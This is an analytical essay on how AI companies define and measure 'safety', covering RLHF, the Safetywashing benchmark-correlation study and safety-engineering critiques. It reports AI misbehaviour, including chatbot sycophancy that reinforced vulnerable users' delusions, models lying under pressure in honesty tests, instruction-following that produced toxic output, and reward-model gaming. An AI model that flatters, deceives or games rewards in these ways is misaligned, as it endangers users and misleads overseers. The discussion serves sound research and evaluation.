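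Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. In its summary of the lessons, OpenAI wrote that it should treat behaviour issues as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks", which classes personality and reliability problems as safety risks.

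Treating sycophancy as a safety problem is justified. OpenAI had noticed that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and someone who has decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine is in danger if the chatbot congratulates them, though the same flattery about a holiday poem is merely irritating. But OpenAI put all personality problems on its list, and most of them endanger nobody. A company can stop a launch over a dull personality without calling it unsafe, as a carmaker can hold back a car because the paint is peeling. The new rule was valuable because it gave somebody the authority to block a launch, which OpenAI could have done without calling it a safety measure.

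### Harm to vulnerable users

Most of the public evidence that flattering chatbots have injured people consists of individual cases. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, suggests that the April update made an older pattern much worse, and asks how often it happens. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill described similar cases in The New York Times. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to identify the harms and compare OpenAI's statements with its actions. Families have since sued OpenAI. These cases show that a dangerous pattern exists, but not how common it is or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

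In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are estimates of how many people in trouble were talking to ChatGPT. Its answers may have harmed some of them and helped others.

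Developers now test for this more directly. For Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which simulated users tried to draw the model into bad answers. Graders assessed every message from the model, while older tests assessed only the last one. Grading every message makes sense because a chatbot may reinforce a delusion gradually, over many messages that each look harmless. Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects. But the users weren't real and the standard was OpenAI's own policy, so we don't know whether fewer real people came to harm.

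This evidence is enough to treat sycophancy as a hazard for people in a mental health crisis. Safety engineers deal with foreseeable dangers before they have an injury rate, and this danger had a known mechanism and many people were exposed to it. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that any change in a chatbot's personality makes it safer.

### The case for a broad label

Before April 2025, OpenAI treated much of the model's behaviour as a product quality issue, which was one reason nobody stopped the update. Some people would conclude that companies should call more of their work safety.

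The best support for this view comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics and policy often assume a system works and skip to whether it is right to use it. Many systems do not work, and people suffer as a result. In Michigan, software for detecting benefit fraud falsely accused thousands of unemployed people, one of whom had to file for bankruptcy. In another case, a faulty face-recognition match led police to arrest the wrong man. The failures collected in the paper, none of which required a superintelligent machine or a malicious user, included attempts at impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release and false claims about what a product could do.

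If broken products injure people, making products work prevents injuries. A bad prediction that leaves someone without an income harms them whether the developer calls it a safety problem or a quality problem. A fault is no less dangerous because the company would have fixed it anyway for commercial reasons. Brakes are a safety feature, even though carmakers also have commercial reasons to make them work. A narrow definition of safety may also leave ordinary defects to staff who cannot stop a release. OpenAI was measuring hallucinations and deception in early 2025, but it used the results mostly to track progress.

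These are good reasons to reject a rule that reserves "safety" for catastrophes or for work without a commercial benefit, but they don't justify calling every repair a safety improvement. Raji and colleagues called their subject "functionality" and still showed that it was serious. In each of the cases above, someone also lost something because a system was put to a particular use. The same faulty predictions would have harmed nobody if the benefits office or the police hadn't used them. A product can also work and still be unsafe, as the accident at the English chemical plant showed.

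### Why the label needs a stated use

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the use matters. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 1% of them are wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. If all the answers are film recommendations, 10,000 people may have a dull evening and no one is injured. Now suppose that all the answers are about drug doses, that people act on 5% of the wrong ones, and that 10% of those actions cause an injury. People act on 500 errors, and 50 of them lead to injuries. The calculation is

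injuries = answers × error rate × share of errors acted on × share of those actions that injure.

Both cases have the same defect, a 1% error rate. They differ only in the last two terms, which depend on the use. Varying the same invented figures shows that accuracy and safety can also change independently.

| Invented case, one million answers | Errors | Errors acted on | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
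| Film recommendations, 1% wrong | 10,000 | Any number | 0 |
| Drug doses, 1% wrong | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 50 |
| Drug doses, 0.5% wrong | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 25 |
| Drug doses, 0.5% wrong, users trust the chatbot more | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 100 |
| Drug doses, 1% wrong, a pharmacist checks most answers | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10 |

If users behave as before, halving the error rate halves the injuries, and the developer can fairly call the improvement a safety gain for people who ask about doses. But people may check a chatbot less as it becomes more accurate. If they start acting on 20% of its errors, the more accurate model leads to twice as many injuries as the original. The pharmacist prevents 40 of the 50 injuries without making the model more accurate. A developer that reports only the error rate would miss both effects.

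For simplicity, the example assumes that an improvement affects every subject equally, which favours the developer. A real chatbot answers questions about both films and medicines. If its overall error rate fell only because it had learned more about films, the number of injuries would not change.

OpenAI's hallucination results for Astra cover only error rates. The company took conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra improved on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates do not represent ordinary use. Neither measure considers what the error was about, so a wrong release date counts the same as a wrong dose. The results are good evidence that Astra is more accurate, but to support a claim about safety, OpenAI would have to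 report the errors for a stated use, such as questions about medicines, and how many of them could have injured someone who followed the advice.

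## Research that improves safety and the product at once

Some research starts as safety work and turns out to improve the product too. The best-known case is preference training, in which a developer trains a model on judgements of which answer is better. Researchers who feared that people would lose control of advanced AI did much of the early work on this method, which later became a standard part of building a chatbot. People in the field still disagree about whether it was safety work. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed approaching such disagreements statistically, by measuring how closely safety test results correlate with models' general ability.

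### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which does not teach it to follow instructions. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story when given the same request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

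1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, many of which customers had sent to OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how much a contractor would like any given answer.
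3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. A contractor who ranks nine answers has in effect made 36 comparisons, and for each pair the training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer),

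where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model is in effect predicting an 88% chance that a contractor would choose it, and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the predicted chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training corrects the scores much more strongly.

In the third step, a model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model moved away from what it had learned in the first step.

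Preference training makes a model do more of whatever the raters reward, which can include being safe, but also being concise or agreeing with the user, so the method isn't specific to preventing harm. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final tests, it asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those qualities.

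### InstructGPT's results

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 examples of how to respond. The last training step for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, which is also a commercial reason to do alignment research.

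InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, though its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

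The results on toxic language were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to answer respectfully, but without that instruction the two were about equal. When prompted to write toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes, and instructing it to be respectful increased its measured bias.

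InstructGPT had become easier to direct, whatever the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even if this could cause harm. They first asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

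The fall in invented facts could well prevent harm to someone relying on a summary of a medical record. But the large overall preference for InstructGPT is evidence of a better product, and most of that preference has no particular connection with safety. Almost half the prompts in one training set asked the model to generate text, such as a story about a bear at the beach.

### The dispute over preference training

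The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, first wrote about the idea in 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He and his colleagues first got the method to work on simulated robots and Atari games. A team at OpenAI completed its first project with language models in 2019, and some members then began applying the method to products, which led to InstructGPT.

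Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. People cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it was in a position to do serious damage. He wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. These also depend on learning from human judgements, so somebody had to get the basic method working first. He also thought it would be hard to interest other researchers in the failures of a method nobody had built.

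The main objection is that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after ChatGPT launched, and a critic in the discussion under it found his argument baffling. The critic considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat format mattered more than RLHF, and that the underlying model had improved in other ways since GPT-3. As evidence, he cited the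 modest differences he had seen between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the later one used full RLHF.

The critic later pointed to the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, then RLHF must have been commercially important. But the claim that Microsoft had done so was another commenter's guess. The comparison of the two OpenAI models is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed their training data at the same time. Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they had seemed, though neither could check their estimates. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

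Another commenter in the same *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discussion pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve little credit for its benefits as well as little blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. The case for RLHF as safety work therefore depends on whether the later research it made possible was worth the acceleration, which the discussion did not settle.

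Christiano wants researchers to show that their RLHF work addresses an important failure, and rejects a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. By that standard, a project that helps people supervise answers they cannot check themselves could count as safety research, but one that only makes a chatbot's emails more agreeable would not, even if both used the same method.

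### The balance between safety and capability

The objection to RLHF reflects a more general worry that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire in this way. They want researchers to improve safety more than they improve general capabilities, which is usually called differential safety progress.

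The balance matters because greater capability can reduce some risks and increase others. A more capable model may make fewer accidental mistakes but give better help to someone planning an attack. A technique that halves the number of dangerous mistakes and leaves the model's other abilities unchanged improves the balance. If a developer gets the same reduction by training a much larger model, the effect on total risk is unclear.

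Hendrycks and Mazeika also think it is simplistic to require every safety project to reduce a risk directly. For example, research that makes a safety feature cheaper can lead more developers to include it. OpenAI's researchers were pleased for a similar reason that InstructGPT lost little performance on standard language tests. They called such losses an "alignment tax" and feared that developers would avoid safety methods that caused large ones. So a commercial benefit can help safety by getting a method adopted, provided that the method makes the system safer.

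### A statistical test

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to find out which safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure something different from capability. They distrusted verbal arguments about which research counts as safety, and for most areas they listed plausible-sounding arguments on both sides under the heading "dubious". Their study covered 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which were further trained to follow instructions.

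They began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that best separates the models, called the first principal component. A model's value on this component is its capability score.

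If there were only two benchmarks, and they tended to rise together, each would get a weight of 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score 0. With the 12 real benchmarks, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

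The team then ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

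where n is the number of models. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Squared difference | Rank on benchmark Y | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

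With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Benchmark X therefore gets 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and benchmark Y gets 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A developer could expect to do well on X just by building a more capable model, but that would be a poor way to improve on Y.

Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. To decide what counts as high, they compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5% among chat models. A safety benchmark with a correlation this high is about as closely related to the capability benchmarks as they are to each other. They treated anything below 40% as low. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the amount of computing used to train the models, where they could find or estimate it.

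### Which benchmarks follow capability

The table gives a selection of the results for chat models. A negative number means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on hard questions | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
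| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Answers that match human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Answers that match human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Coping with altered or misleading text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
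| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the benchmarks most relevant to preference training. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, language models grade conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences. Researchers had used both to test alignment, but Ren and colleagues found that the scores largely track capability. This is unsurprising, because people tend to prefer answers from a model that knows more.

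The results on ethics depend on whether a benchmark tests what a model knows or how it behaves. More capable models were better at recognising which actions people consider wrong, but they behaved no better in the MACHIAVELLI adventures and were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same among base models, at −65.6%. These models have had no preference training, so that training cannot be the whole explanation.

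The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Among chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, and lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 80% confidence scores 0.10, with 0.01 coming from miscalibration and 0.09 from its remaining errors. If a second model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated but gets a much worse score of 0.24.

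Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety, which is a form of safetywashing. The underlying mistake is to assume that two things differ because they have different names, which psychologists call the "jangle fallacy".

### From models to techniques

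These correlations describe differences among models, not the effect of any particular technique. For example, contractors preferred the small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, even though InstructGPT's training had slightly lowered scores on some standard language tests. Human preference can follow capability closely across dozens of models and still respond strongly to a technique that adds little or no capability. The 78.7% figure for MT-Bench therefore does not show that preference training is merely capability work.

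InstructGPT also shows that a gain separate from capability isn't necessarily a safety gain. Its training made a model of a given size much more likely to follow instructions, including requests for toxic text. The statistical test can rule out the possibility that a model has a better safety score simply because it is more capable, but researchers still have to show that the score is related to harm.

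A more direct test of a technique is to apply it to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may work well for comparing techniques on a single model, but they object that researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early researchers studying how models cope with corrupted images proposed measures that adjusted for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks that are hard to misuse, but a careful before-and-after comparison is still valid.

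A correlation can also arise if companies that spend more on computing spend more on safety training too, since their larger models would then score better on safety partly because of deliberate safety work. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If the safety scores of five models rise from 50.1 to 50.5 in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but the gain is trivial. Ren and colleagues recognise this, and worry most about benchmarks where scores also rise steeply with capability.

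The 40% threshold is less precise than it looks. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0% to 70%. The uncertainty is probably greater here because several of the models came from the same families and so were not fully independent. Correlations of 80% or more are convincing, but there is little reason to treat a benchmark at 46% very differently from one at 33%.

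### Low correlations and useful gains

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. Safety scores assigned by tossing coins would on average have no correlation with capability, and they would be worthless. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the less capability-driven benchmarks with one another. It reports that many of them correlated very weakly with each other, except for the three sets of jailbreaks, whose results clearly agreed. The benchmarks may measure separate kinds of safety, or some may mostly measure noise. In either case, a better score on one of them does not entitle a developer to claim that its model is safer in general.

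A safety benchmark with a strong negative correlation with capability can be just as redundant as one with a positive correlation. The WMDP benchmark contains weapons-relevant questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and gives a higher safety score for wrong answers, so it is in effect a capability test with the scores reversed. It is still useful because a developer can't improve the result by making the model more capable and has to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge, although a very weak model would also do well on it.

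The same problem affects tests of behaviour. Researchers generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), although some now also consider how helpful the refusal is. A model that tries to do something harmful and fails may look as safe as one that refuses. For example, AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, scores a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with valid results on AgentHarm and two other safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, scored as the safest on AgentHarm.

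A gain that comes entirely from capability may still prevent harm, for example if a larger model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that capability will keep improving anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. That is sensible advice about where to spend research money, but a hospital choosing a model wants to know which one will injure fewer patients. It has no reason to care whether the improvement came from a safety team. A developer could truthfully tell the hospital that the model is safer for this use while having made no differential safety progress.

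### Newer models

The chat models in the 2024 study included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far behind current systems. Later studies support much of the argument but not every number. Safety researchers now use two of the former safety benchmarks in the table to measure general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and Wang and colleagues use GPQA.

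Researchers have also built better tests of honesty. TruthfulQA mostly rewards a model for knowing the right answer, but a model can be mistaken without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. It counts a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not reliably more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a similar pattern among open models. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was accurate 86% of the time but honest only 69%. Its honesty score rose to 74% with extended reasoning turned off.

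*PropensityBench* measured how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found that this inclination was only weakly connected with general capability. That fits the earlier finding that a model's capability predicts its behaviour less well than it predicts its knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The benchmark's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the researchers counted only how often models labelled harmless records correctly. The usual score is also weak because labelling every record unsafe would earn 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

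Wang and colleagues' results also show how unstable correlations from small samples can be. Among seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64, which suggested a conflict between the two. Among 18 models it was 0.02. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability in the 2024 study, but here the correlation was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 in a larger group of 41. The two studies used different jailbreaks and capability measures, so this is not a direct replication, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

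All of these studies predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the 2024 analysis on such models would also require harder capability benchmarks, because several of the original 12 can no longer rank the leading models, which now get nearly everything right on them.

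## How the label builds credibility

Finding out whether a safety score reflects more than general capability takes results from dozens of models and someone who can analyse them. A hospital manager choosing a chatbot, an engineer weighing a job offer and a legislator drafting a bill have neither, so they mostly have to trust what the developer says. That makes the word "safety" valuable to developers, including any that have done little to earn it.

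### Why outsiders take the developer's word

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about how their models behave in use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list users' conversations, safety incident reports, the data that shaped the model's behaviour, and internal test results. They think this makes safety claims nearly impossible for outsiders to verify. They contrast AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, which have independent testing and compulsory disclosure. Developers also have a legal reason to keep their logs private, since a plaintiff could use any that show bias or manipulation. Outside groups such as Apollo Research test some models, but they depend on the developer for access.

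*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) predicts that a company known for safe development will find it easier to attract customers and the best staff. The safety label can also spread to jobs that have little to do with safety. One critic complained to a careers organisation that its job board listed IT support at OpenAI under AI safety.

A label that costs nothing cannot separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful. If every developer calls its models safe, a buyer who hears the claim still has a 50% chance of dealing with a careful one. Now suppose that when a risk comes to light, careful developers delay the product 60% of the time and careless ones 15% of the time. For a buyer who sees a delay,

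chance that the developer is careful = (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80%.

A delay of this sort is a costly signal, an act people believe because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. But a delay can be expensive and still be weak evidence. If the risk were so embarrassing that careless developers would also delay half the time, the same calculation would give only 55%. To judge a developer's sacrifice, we therefore have to ask how likely a company that cared only about money would have been to make it too.

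### The word "safetywashing"

In his 2022 post *Safetywashing*, on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl proposed that word, modelled on "greenwashing", for the abuse of this trust. He argued that as AI alignment attracted more money, attention and people, more of those people would have a reason to exaggerate how good their projects were for alignment. His example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood it, the company reasoned that the work would involve collecting feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted that he knew only what was on the company's website.

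He did not think everyone who does this is lying. He wrote that some hotel managers who put up signs about reusing towels surely care about the environment, though he suspected that hotels would care less if water were cheaper. The term may be older than his post, since a commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

A second forum post, published in January 2023 but drafted before its author noticed Scholl's, described the harm in more detail. It said that safetywashing confuses people about which problems matter. People who want to reduce the danger may work for a company that is adding to it, or give it money. The public may feel safer than it should and prepare less. A company that already has the public's approval also has less reason to pay for the work that would justify it. The post also described how a company might safetywash, for example by setting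 up a safety team, publicising it, and giving it little power.

Another of its examples was a company that says "safety" when it means that a model is unbiased and not hateful. A reader objected that such work does make AI safer, and that researchers who find the case for human extinction weak, and work on sexist systems or faulty medical diagnoses instead, could be unfairly accused of safetywashing. The reader added that anybody can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation could be used against people with different priorities. The author replied that the trouble starts when a company finds the larger danger too hard, works on bias because it knows how to, and calls the result safety. That is a fair distinction, but it depends on the company's motives, which outsiders can't see. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem when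 they adopted the term in 2024, because their correlations can show that a benchmark mostly measures capability, whatever its users intended.

### How three companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen because their chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's site for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), collected the top 25 results, and excluded duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. This left 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages, all collected by July 2025.

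They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some people's power or point of view seem natural. De drafted a set of codes, such as "enforcement limitations" and "cautious innovation", and refined them with Lima. The two then independently coded five documents from each company, compared their work, and repeated the exercise. De applied the finished codes to all the documents, and the team looked for patterns in the results, including what the companies left out.

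The paper found that the companies wrote much more about responsibility than about accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has happened. They described safety as a task they share with governments, researchers and users. Google, for instance, asked governments for guidance and published rules for how people should use its models. But the documents did not make clear who would face consequences if a model hurt somebody. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

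Sharing responsibility is reasonable because safety depends partly on the user, but developers are still responsible for dealing with foreseeable misuse. A company that describes everyone's duties without saying who is liable gets credit for diligence while taking on little risk.

The companies also presented themselves as uniquely qualified to manage AI. When OpenAI set up a safety committee, it named its technical experts and outside advisers, such as a retired US Army general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so the committee as first formed was hardly independent of the management it advised. In its charter, OpenAI argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This may be partly right, because it is hard to study the risks of a model you do not have. But by that reasoning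 almost any project that makes OpenAI's models more powerful contributes to safety, so the word no longer distinguishes safety work from the rest of the company's development.

De and colleagues also found comparisons with dangerous industries. Anthropic argued, sensibly, that AI needs evaluations, just as nuclear power stations have constant radiation monitoring and new aircraft go through extensive flight tests. A reader could easily conclude that AI models already pass something equivalent, but someone other than the manufacturer has to approve an aircraft's design.

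The study shows less about the word "safety" than its title suggests. The documents it found cover a broad range of topics partly because the search included words such as "trust" and "responsibility", so that range can't show how broadly the companies use "safety" itself. De and colleagues chose the wider terms deliberately because they regard inclusion, fair access and accountability as parts of safety. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretations and do not generalise. They also did not test how the documents affect readers, so customers and legislators may skim past this language without believing it.

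### Terms borrowed from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who works on safety-critical software, thinks that AI companies use the vocabulary of her profession without meeting its standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) starts by distinguishing a requirement from a safety requirement. A requirement describes what somebody wants a system to do. For example, a self-driving car should get into the correct lane before a turn. The related safety requirement is that the car must not cross into another lane if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared.

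Khlaaf argues that making an AI system pursue human values is a requirement of the first kind, because it describes what people want from the system. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do even when it meets its requirements. A developer that treats alignment as safety can therefore show that its model behaves as intended without ever looking for hazards. Alignment researchers could answer that their intentions include not hurting people. Khlaaf responds that well-meant specifications still produce dangers nobody foresaw, so somebody has to search for them separately. The accident at the English chemical plant supports her argument.

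Khlaaf extended the argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They call the borrowing "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to prove that a system stays below that limit in a stated setting. Industrial standards express such limits as numbers, in four levels. The strictest allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten.

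Khlaaf and Myers West found nothing comparable in AI companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind described a safety case as the basis for setting a target, but a safety case should show that a system meets a target someone else has set. Another company proposed to argue that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but did not define a catastrophe or say what probability of one would be acceptable. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas AI developers use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military officials who recognise these terms will assume that a product meets the standards normally associated with them.

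They show convincingly that the standards differ, but they do not identify an official who was misled by the difference. The numerical limits also come from equipment with a narrow job, such as shutting down a reactor, and there is no obvious way to calculate one for a general-purpose chatbot. Khlaaf accepts this but, unlike most developers, concludes that nobody can establish that a model is safe if nobody can state the conditions in which it will operate. A developer that disagrees could still call its document an argument about risk instead of a safety case.

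The borrowed methods have also had little independent scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on safety cases by AI companies and research institutes, and reports that none of the cited work on alignment had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast. The work may still be correct, but some of its credibility comes from the familiar name.

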